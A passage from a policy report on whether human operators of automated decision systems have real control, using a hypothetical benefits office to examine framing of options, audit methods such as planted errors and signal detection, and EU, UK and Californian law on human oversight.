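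- *epistemic access*, meaning that she knows enough about her situation, including which interventions are possible and what they would do;
- *self-control*, meaning that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

The first three requirements together make an operator morally responsible, so the account amounts to defining effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each requirement can fail separately. An operator who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be too bored to concentrate, and so lack self-control. A manager who must hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness may have conflicting intentions. Because an operator needs all four, small weaknesses compound. If each requirement held independently in 90% of files, all four would hold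 in only about 66%.

Sterz and colleagues say that *pseudo-options*, which only seem to influence the system, do not provide causal power. Examples are a broken stop button and interventions that the workplace ignores by default. The officer's three actions are all real, but whether she has enough causal power depends on which risk the assessor has in mind. She can prevent a wrongful suspension by demanding documents instead, but she cannot spare the man ten days of worry or help an underpaid claimant whose file never reached her.

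The missing call also limits her epistemic access, since she may not know that she could make one. Whether her access is sufficient again depends on the assessor, because Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the relevant objectives and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting.

Preselecting cases can both help and hinder oversight, but their account lists it only as a help. In their example, a tool sets aside job applicants whom the software has obviously assessed fairly, so that the operator can concentrate on the rest. She then knows more about the cases she sees but less about the others, and the tool's criterion for "obviously fair" becomes part of the frame.

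They also mention, as an encouraging result, a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the machine proceeds alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. Suppose the benefits office used this method and set the probability at 95%. On average, the right action could still be missing from as many as three lists in 60, and an officer limited to the list could not choose it. But the office would know roughly how often its lists might omit the right action, which it does not know about the present screen.

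*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* applies these requirements to the design of oversight jobs and suggests that stimulating work and more autonomy may help with attention and motivation. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some evidence on the first two requirements. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. This evidence is about how people feel, however, and an officer choosing among three actions may feel well informed even though the right one is missing.

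### Properties that engineers can build in

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties to design for:

- The people and the AI work within an explicit domain of morally significant situations.
- They have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
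- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property adapts an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this specification to include what a system *ought* to do. For example, the fact that a hammer can be used as a weapon does not make that use acceptable.

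In one of the two test cases, software frames the employer's options. Job candidates record video interviews, and the software scores their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. It was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who pass. Neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores, so the employer chooses the pass mark without knowing what separates high scorers from low scorers. If past reviews favoured people who smile a lot, lowering the pass mark will admit more candidates, but the software will still rank those who smile a lot first.

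An explicit moral domain would help in such a case, because someone would have to write down which situations the software may handle. In the benefits office, that document might exclude any file with back pay from the standard list of actions. Compatible representations would require a risk score of 87 to have the same meaning for the officer as it has in the system.

The third property most directly addresses the complaint that operators are held responsible for decisions they did not control. An office can satisfy it either by letting the officer add actions to the list or by announcing that she is no longer responsible for what the list leaves out. The second option is fairer to her than the present arrangement, but it doesn't change the letter sent to the man in arrears.

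### Controllability, authority and contestability

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) considers the person affected by the decision. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department, was writing in a personal capacity. He proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. Unless all three are met, he argues, a human in the loop can mask delegation to the machine.

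In his view, control is a property of the whole arrangement around the operator, and an override button does not provide it. It depends on what information reaches her, how much time she has, whether she understands how the system can fail, whether she is technically able to intervene, and whether she has real permission to act on her own judgement. He takes up a parliamentary committee's argument that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply a product of the system's output. An officer who knows a file only through the system's summary would not meet this standard, however much authority she had.

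Contestability requires that the claimant know AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision, and have an effective way to do so. A challenge can reveal a missing option that nobody in the office has noticed. The claimant knows why his income jumped, and if the letter includes a telephone number that someone answers, he can call and explain, even though the system's list didn't include calling him.

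Relying on claimants has limits, though. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 12 of the officer's 60 decisions were wrong and 5% of those claimants complained, she would hear from fewer than one on average. Someone the system never selected receives no letter, and so may not know there is anything to contest.

| Account | What it requires of the final choice | What it requires of the framing |
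|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The outcome responds to the relevant human reasons | Someone understands the system and their own responsibility, but this need not be the operator |
| Sterz and colleagues | The operator can reduce the risk, knows how, is able to act and wants to | The operator knows enough about her situation; preselection counts as a help |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Responsibility matches ability and authority | Designers state the system's moral limits |
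| Crick | The reviewer has information, independence, permission and time | People affected can find out about the AI's role and challenge it |

An assessor who already suspects a bad frame can use any of these accounts to expose it, but none of them includes a step for identifying which cases or actions the system left out.

### When a person makes the result worse

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, doubts that policymakers should want a human in the loop so often, because some systems may work less well with one. A ship's defences may have to respond faster than a person can think. Hundreds of drones in a swarm may share information and change course together in ways that no supervisor can follow.

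The same thing can happen even when the operator isn't rushed. Suppose a system gets 97 of 100 decisions right. Its operator corrects two of the three mistakes but overturns four correct decisions, leaving only 95 right. If she is there to improve safety, her changes do harm overall.

Davidovic's other argument is the most direct account of framing in this literature. Developers test a weapon system together with its operators. When the system and operators together make mistakes, the developers often keep changing how the screen presents information until operators reliably accept the correct answer. She imagines software that recognises targets better than people do, but that testers distrust whenever a target is next to an object that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading information, and the testers' decisions improve.

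Nobody in this example behaves badly, and accuracy goes up. But the operator now agrees with the machine partly because the developers have removed her grounds for disagreeing. If the next object really is a school bus, she may not see it. Developers of the benefits system might likewise notice that officers hesitate whenever the screen mentions back pay, find that the hesitation is usually unnecessary, and delete the mention.

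### What control is for

Davidovic argues that the right form of control depends on why people want it. There are at least five possible purposes, and each puts the person in a different place.

When the purpose of human control is *safety and precision*, a person should be involved wherever the evidence shows that she reduces mistakes, though there may be no such place. *Responsibility* requires clearly assigning duties to someone who has good grounds for relying on the system. *Dignity* may require a person to take the final step. *Consent and democratic participation* require a role for the people whom the decisions affect. A visible human presence serves *institutional stability* by maintaining public trust, even if it changes no outcomes.

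That last purpose fits badly with the others because a deployer could achieve it with nominal control, and the public's trust would then be based on a mistake. It may explain why some arrangements survive even though the operator almost never changes a result, but it is a poor reason to call them meaningful.

The list also contains the main reply to the argument from performance. If a person's involvement matters for dignity or consent, it may be worth accepting a few extra mistakes, as it is when a court hears a defendant whose guilt seems obvious. People can also reasonably disagree about how to measure what "works better", as the pilots did about how much fuel and time a wider margin from a storm was worth.

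Davidovic shares the aims of safety, dignity and responsibility but thinks that human control often provides only the appearance of them. She is right about many cases in practice. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, for example, gives no patient a hearing. But her objection applies to nominal control, and it does not show that a careful hearing by someone with real options would be worthless. Whether the dignity argument justifies keeping an operator therefore depends on whether the deployer is willing to give the operator those options and the time to use them.

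### Control by whom, and over what

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "meaningful human control" itself, because philosophers find several meanings in each word. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or it may describe the human, since only someone with the right training can oversee software that reads X-rays. It may also refer to the things that matter in life, such as what counts as a good job candidate, on the view that people should not leave those judgements to machines. "Human" may mean the operator, the designer, the government or the person affected. "Control" may cover the data from which a system learns, the information it receives, the results it may produce, or the settings in which anyone may use it.

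In the benefits office, different parties control different things. The officer has some control over the results in 60 files. The vendor controls the data the system learned from, the office decides which records to feed it, and parliament can decide whether such a system may judge claims. The claimant controls very little. A statement that the office keeps "meaningful human control" could be true of any one of these parties and false of the rest.

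### Control before the decision

If others have more control than the operator, perhaps they should exercise it openly and in advance. The military already does this with Aegis, an American naval defence system that can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. By choosing among preset "doctrines" beforehand, its commander decides which kinds of threat the system may handle alone and which need a person's approval.

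Davidovic sees no important moral difference between picking one target and drawing a box on a map and describing the targets inside it, as long as the information is equally good. Wood's soldier, who planned around his weapon's limits and could not call it back, also exercised control in advance. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

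Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, thinks that NATO's existing targeting procedures could provide enough control even if nobody is involved in the attack itself. Commanders who follow them will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can do what the commanders intend, and a commander who uses one elsewhere is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time, and an official duty to understand all this does not ensure that anyone does.

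They also suggest changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. The benefits office could similarly keep difficult files away from the system by sending every claim with back pay straight to a person, without a list.

Early control has one clear advantage over approval: it can change how the system frames the options, which control at the moment of decision comes too late to do. An official who writes the list of actions can include the telephone call for every claimant at once, whereas the officer can at best notice that it is missing, one file at a time. Changing what the system looks for could also help the 4,940 people whose files the officer never opens.

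This approach is weak because nobody can describe every case in advance. Davidovic's condition that the information be equally good is hard to meet, because the person who draws the box does not yet know who will walk into it. Suppose the official tests her rule carefully and it gives the right result in 57 files out of 60. Somebody still has to deal with the other three, and an officer would have to read all 60 to find them. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much a mistake would harm the claimant. Even an officer who finds all three may be unable to help if she can choose only from the official's list.

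Early control can therefore replace a decision in the individual case when there is no time for one, as with an incoming missile, or when exceptions are rare and easy to reverse. In other cases, early control and individual decisions depend on each other. The officer needs permission to take steps that are not on the list, and the official who can add to the list needs to know when she does. If the officer telephones a claimant and the software has no box for recording the call, the official will not learn that anyone needed that option.

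## How to measure whether an operator's control is real

An auditor who visits the benefits office has to infer how much control the officer has by watching her and her screen and by reading the log of what she approved and refused. The override rate, which is the share of the system's proposals that the officer refuses or changes, is easy to calculate from the log but also easy to misread.

### Why the override rate misleads

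Suppose a system makes 100 proposals and 5 are wrong. One operator refuses exactly those 5, and another refuses 5 at random. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second operator catches an average of 0.25 errors and overturns an average of 4.75 good proposals. About 77% of the time, he catches no errors. If each good proposal he overturns leads to a worse result, an average of 9.5 cases go wrong, compared with 5 if nobody had reviewed them.

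Real audits also produce ambiguous figures. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. According to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), outside auditors found that officers accepted what it recommended 95% of the time. This figure is as ambiguous as the earlier ones because either of the two operators above would produce it.

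The override rate can still prompt a closer look. In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output.

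That comparison can identify an operator who approves everything, but only with enough cases. If one proposal in 400 is wrong, an excellent operator who sees 60 files will correctly approve all of them about 86% of the time. The comparison cannot identify the random operator, whose 5% refusal rate matches the system's error rate.

### Planting errors

A more direct method is to insert errors into cases where the auditor knows the right answer and count how many the operator catches. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that the idea was familiar by 1964, when Broadbent discussed it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

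Airports routinely test whether screeners notice threats. With *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation authority would use the responses to judge security teams. The European Union now requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

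In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1,199,838 of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell strong screeners from weak ones. The usual minimum is a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. Reaching it took 93 to 189 images per screener, depending on the half-year. Reaching 0.9, the ideal when a score affects someone's job, took 357 to 728.

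They then checked the scores against about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. The screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so the scores predict how well screeners detect real objects. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the smuggled ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

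In the benefits office, the auditor could add fictitious claims to the officer's queue, each with a wrong proposal, such as suspending a payment when the payslips explain the arrears. The software would have to intercept the officer's answers to these claims before they reached the payment system. If she refuses 14 of 20 wrong proposals, her catch rate is 70%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If she refuses 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. The airport projected items onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an officer with 60 files a week would see fewer than two fictitious claims a week, and reaching 100 would take more than a year.

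Testing human reviewers with planted cases is mostly still a proposal for automated decisions outside airports. EDPS offers threat image projection as a model, and ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider. Researchers have done something similar in experiments. In one that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

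### Sensitivity and bias

A catch rate on its own rewards suspicion, since an officer who refuses everything catches every error. The auditor also needs to know how often she refuses good proposals. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which combines the two rates. If H is the share of bad proposals she refuses and F is the share of good ones she refuses, then

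d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first result, d′, is her *sensitivity*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check recommendations, describes it as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The second, c, is her *criterion*, or bias. The higher it is, the more evidence she needs before she refuses.

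| Officer | Refuses bad proposals | Refuses good proposals | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

B and C have the same catch rate but need different help. B can tell good proposals from bad about as well as A can, but is more reluctant to refuse, perhaps because the office requires written reasons for refusals. Dropping that rule might be enough. C cannot tell good proposals from bad at all, so he needs better records, more time or more training.

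Buser and colleagues could not make this distinction for the airport screeners because the airport did not count false alarms separately. It recorded hits and misses for the projected items, but its count of other rejected bags included both false alarms and ordinary breaches, such as large bottles of liquid.

Small samples distort the results. The operator who refused exactly the five bad proposals has a refusal rate of 100% for bad proposals and 0% for good ones, which makes d′ infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. This gives him a d′ of about 3.8. An equally perfect record on 100 bad proposals and 1,900 good ones would give about 6.0, so an auditor should compare only people who have judged similar numbers of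 cases.

A shift in the criterion can be appropriate. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best operator uses one criterion when the system raises an alert and another when it does not. If a system is usually right, it makes sense to require stronger evidence before contradicting it. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the officer's criterion suits the system's accuracy and the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

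### Recording the operator's answer first

If the officer commits to an answer before seeing the system's, the auditor can also compare that answer with the system's and with the officer's final decision. The EDPS wants auditors to assess whether operators should work in this order, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists the rate of disagreement between the operator's first answer and the system's as an indicator.

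Suppose the auditor does this for 100 files whose right answers are known.

| Officer's first answer | System's answer | Files | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Right in 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | She switches to the system's answer in 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | She switches to the system's answer in 3 |
| Wrong in the same way | Wrong | 5 | Wrong in 5 |

She disagreed with the system in 25 files and gave way in 19, but the ordinary log would show only the 6 overrides.

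The same record measures *appropriate reliance*, which means following good advice and resisting bad advice. She followed the system in 80% of the files where its answer was right and her own was wrong, but kept her own answer in only 40% of the files where hers was right and the system's was wrong. Her final decisions were right in 88 files, more than the 75 she would have got right alone but fewer than the 90 the system would have got right without her.

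The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for testing both kinds of reliance in every high-risk use. EDPS summarises a related experiment by the European Union's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw no recommendations, some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

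The measure has weaknesses. The 40% in the example is based on only five files. An officer who knows the system's answer is coming may also stop thinking hard about her first answer, or write what she expects the system to propose. The five files in which both were wrong look like agreement, so if neither she nor the system suggests telephoning the claimant, the record won't show that they missed this option.

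### Tests aimed at the frame

To detect framing, an auditor has to change what the operator sees or examine what the system doesn't show her. Showing the same case in two versions is a standard experimental method. The other two tests below use a list of options that omits the right answer and a sample of cases the system did not select. They are adaptations developed in this report for the benefits office, though auditors elsewhere may already use similar ones.

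For the first test, the auditor randomly divides comparable officers into two equal groups and gives them all the same file. The first group sees the reason that mentions only the jump in income, and the second sees the one that mentions the arrears. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second approve a suspension, framing accounts for 30 percentage points. With 100 officers in each group, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The 30 points are a net figure, and the wording might move some officers in the opposite direction, so the share whose decision depends on it could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

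Two recent experiments made such a comparison. In one that EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but their thresholds for accepting evidence differed. With the hypothesis-based design, the threshold stayed close to that of people without AI. An audit that measured only accuracy would have missed this difference.

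The two-version test does not identify the better version, since the reason that mentions the arrears may be more informative. A difference of zero also does not prove that the frame is neutral, because both versions might omit the telephone call. Few offices have 200 officers, so an auditor might instead give 20 officers ten files each and randomise the version for each file. The result would be less precise, because one person's ten decisions tend to resemble each other.

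The test for a missing option uses 20 pairs of similar planted files. The right action in every file is to telephone the claimant, but the list of options includes it in only one file of each pair. Suppose the officer chooses the call in 17 of the 20 files that list it. When it is missing, she asks a supervisor, writes a note or rejects the whole list in only 3 files, and picks the mildest available action in the rest. She evidently knows when a call is appropriate, so the drop from 17 to 3 comes from the list. The planners who copied Weasel's omission faced a similar list, although that experiment was not designed as an audit.

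Before running this test, the auditor should check whether the screen lets the operator do anything outside the list. If it doesn't, the operator will score zero however skilled she is. The rulebook, claimants' complaints and officers who did the job before the system arrived are better sources of missing actions worth testing than the system's own documentation.

Sampling cases that the system never surfaced can reveal a different gap. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects a low-scoring candidate with a click. An auditor who examined only the successful applications would approve of the process. In the benefits office, the auditor would draw files at random from the 4,940 that the system did not select and give them to a reader who cannot see the risk scores.

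The size of the sample limits what a clean result can prove. If a reader finds no mistakes in n files, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time AI saves, applies this rule to 140 AI-drafted briefs with no natural errors and gets a 95% upper bound of 2.1%. It calls the calculation generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of documents.

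Suppose the reader checks 150 benefits files in 25 hours and finds no errors. The error rate is then probably below 2%, but errors could still affect almost 99 of the 4,940 people. Lowering that upper limit to about 25 people would take 600 files without an error and 100 hours of checking. EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. It also warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and may not help people whose files aren't sampled.

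### Objections to these tests

Operators may learn to recognise planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A fictitious benefits claim could look just as odd if the employer's address did not exist, so planted files would be safer if they were built from real past mistakes with the details changed.

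Buser and colleagues found that average scores rose over the four years, and could not tell whether the screeners were improving or remembering the images. They recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%. Recognition inflates the scores, but they still predicted the results of the covert tests.

Planting errors also changes how people work. Airports project fake threats onto screeners' displays partly because people struggle to watch for rare events, so a screener may be more alert than she would be if only real threats appeared. That helps security, but it makes the catch rate a poor guide to how well people would catch errors in an office that plants none. *Counting the Bandages* likewise warns that planted defects can overstate detection.

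Rare errors are hard to study without planting some. If one proposal in 400 is wrong and the officer catches 70% of planted errors, about 0.75 wrong proposals per 1,000 should get past her. Confirming that rate from natural errors would mean checking thousands of decisions. The estimate holds only if she catches natural errors as often as planted ones, which the covert tests give reason to doubt.

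Sometimes nobody knows the correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the standard for a good decision can shift over time, and that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. Auditors can plant errors only in clear-cut cases, so an audit based on them may cover only the easiest part of the job. The two-version test largely avoids this problem. If approvals fall by 30 points when only the wording changes, the wording is affecting the decisions, whether or not suspension was right.

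### Checklists, experiments and the choice of test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to audit oversight. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has told the operator about automation bias. In an empirical test, operators would supervise a system for a set period, and the auditor would count the errors they detect and correct. Checklists need few resources, but oversight that does not work can still pass. Empirical tests need specialists, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and they may have to be repeated when the software or the staff change.

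Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by experimenting when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss many cases of nominal control, because they clearly pass the checklist. The benefits officer has training, a refusal button and formal authority, so she would pass and no experiment would be run. It would be better to decide when to experiment based on how much harm a missed error could do.

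*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It lists three ways to achieve this, from least to most demanding. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The officer whose final decisions were right in 88 files catches some errors but doesn't meet the third standard, because the system alone would have got 90 right.

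Gaube and colleagues' framework includes a template that records the task, the system, the people and how they monitor and intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that having two designated overseers could diffuse responsibility. The template also separates supervising single decisions from reviewing patterns across many, and the people who review patterns would be well placed to sample files the system did not select. But it has no separate entry for cases or options that the system leaves out, and they leave open how to evaluate whether oversight works.

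*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives more specific indicators, including how many planted faults a reviewer catches without help and how the median review time compares with the time available. Comparing times is a useful early check because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. A deployer could detect a workload like that from its records before testing reviewers with planted faults.

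With so many possible measures, a deployer may pick one that it passes. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a deployer could defend any approach in hindsight as the best possible. Suppose an arrangement with only nominal control has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests. A deployer that runs all five and publishes the best result has a 67% chance of reporting a pass.

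An outside auditor can prevent this by choosing the tests, the cases and the pass marks before seeing any results, and then publishing all of them. EDPS recommends regular external audits, and reports proposals by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate auditors and disclose the results of empirical tests. The auditor still depends on the deployer for files, so a deployer could keep troublesome claims out of the pool the auditor samples from. If the office's accounts show 5,000 open claims but the pool contains 4,700, the auditor should ask for the other 300 before reading any files.

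## What laws and treaties ask of the human

An audit may show that an operator's control is nominal, but the law determines whether the deployer has to do anything about it. In the benefits office, a legal duty might cover how 60 files were chosen from 5,000 and which three actions were offered for each, or only the officer's final approval.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, and software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Under Article 14, the provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The operator must be able to understand the system's "capacities and limitations", interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and stop the system. Article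 26 requires the deployer to choose operators with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring that the operator be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* objects that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias often stems from how the deployer organises the work. Awareness helps even less with framing, because an officer may distrust every recommendation on her screen and still not realise that the list omits an option, such as a telephone call.

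Most of these powers apply after the system has produced its output. The officer can reject all three actions, but nobody has to offer her a fourth. The wording on limitations covers more, because a provider that knows its system never looks for underpayments could hardly claim that an operator who hasn't been told this understands the system's limits. Telling her would still not change which files she receives.

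The Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This makes the deployer less likely to act on a false match. But both people examine the match the system proposed, so neither is likely to find the person it should have matched instead.

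The Act also exempts a system used in one of the listed areas from high-risk status if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it performs only a "preparatory task". The recitals mention indexing, searching and translating files. Much of the framing happens during preparation, so a deployer could be tempted to describe a powerful sorting tool as clerical help. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so the benefits office's risk score would remain high-risk. A program that only summarised claimants' letters might be exempt, even if its summaries left out the arrears.

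None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The Act provides for national supervisors and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 14 does not specify how many errors an operator must catch or how much time she must have for each case. McClune's (2026) complaint in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says how companies should meet the oversight duty therefore has some basis, though the claim that nobody says how anyone will enforce it is too strong.

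### A score that counted as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would make the contract exception easier to use.

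European data protection authorities say in guidance that a token gesture of approval is not enough to take a decision outside the rule, although the word "solely" seems to let any approval do so. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

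SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which information it had used or how much weight each item carried. It called these trade secrets and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

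The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. According to the ruling, there would be a gap in people's legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would owe them no explanation because it decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

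This reasoning is relevant to framing because it places the decision where the outcome is effectively settled, even if another organisation formally decides later. The benefits officer is in a similar position to the bank. She cannot explain to the man with the arrears why his file scored 87 or why telephoning him was not an option, because somebody else decided both before she saw the file.

It is less clear how far the reasoning extends. A low SCHUFA score pointed to one result, whereas the officer's list gives her three options. A lawyer for the claimant could argue that the officer draws on the list completely, since she never chooses anything outside it. The office could reply that the list decided nothing, because she could have picked a mild action or a severe one. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle that dispute, and it is even harder to apply to the 4,940 claimants the system did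 not select, because it is doubtful whether leaving a file alone is a "decision" about anyone.

The court also did not say how much reliance counts as "strong". Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score changes few results. If it would have refused only 40, the score changes more than half. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so a judge assessing how strongly the bank relies on the score needs to compare its decisions with and without the score, as auditors do.

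In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that it could help to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. From such an explanation, the man with the arrears could learn that the jump in his income had triggered the review, but not that the office could have telephoned him, because different data would not have added that option to the list.

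### British and Californian definitions of involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them put their case and contest it, and provides human intervention. Tighter limits apply where the decision involves sensitive data, such as health records.

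Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision is "reached by means of profiling", which includes looking at what happened before the human approved it. In the benefits office, the risk score is profiling because it evaluates a claimant's finances, so relying heavily on it counts against the office. Leaving the telephone call off the list of possible actions is not profiling, because the list does not evaluate anybody. The Act does not specify how much profiling is too much, but it lets ministers make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement.

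The change may reduce one incentive to pretend that a human is making the decisions. Under the old rule, an organisation that admitted its decisions were solely automated needed an exception to make them at all. Now it can usually make them lawfully if it provides the safeguards. It still has some reason to pretend, because an operator who approves without looking lets it avoid providing those safeguards.

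In a September 2026 report on AI regulation, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote, "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", in a passage that Crick quotes. The committee expects reviewers to form an independent view, which would be hard to do from the system's summary and three actions alone, so its standard addresses how the system frames the options more directly than the Act does. It also recommended a risk-based AI bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent statutory regulator, but its recommendations are not law. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) calls for human control at the stages where it matters, which could include the selection of cases, but it is guidance and not law either.

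California has written the most concrete definition. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making apply to businesses that make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

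- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- analyse the output along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

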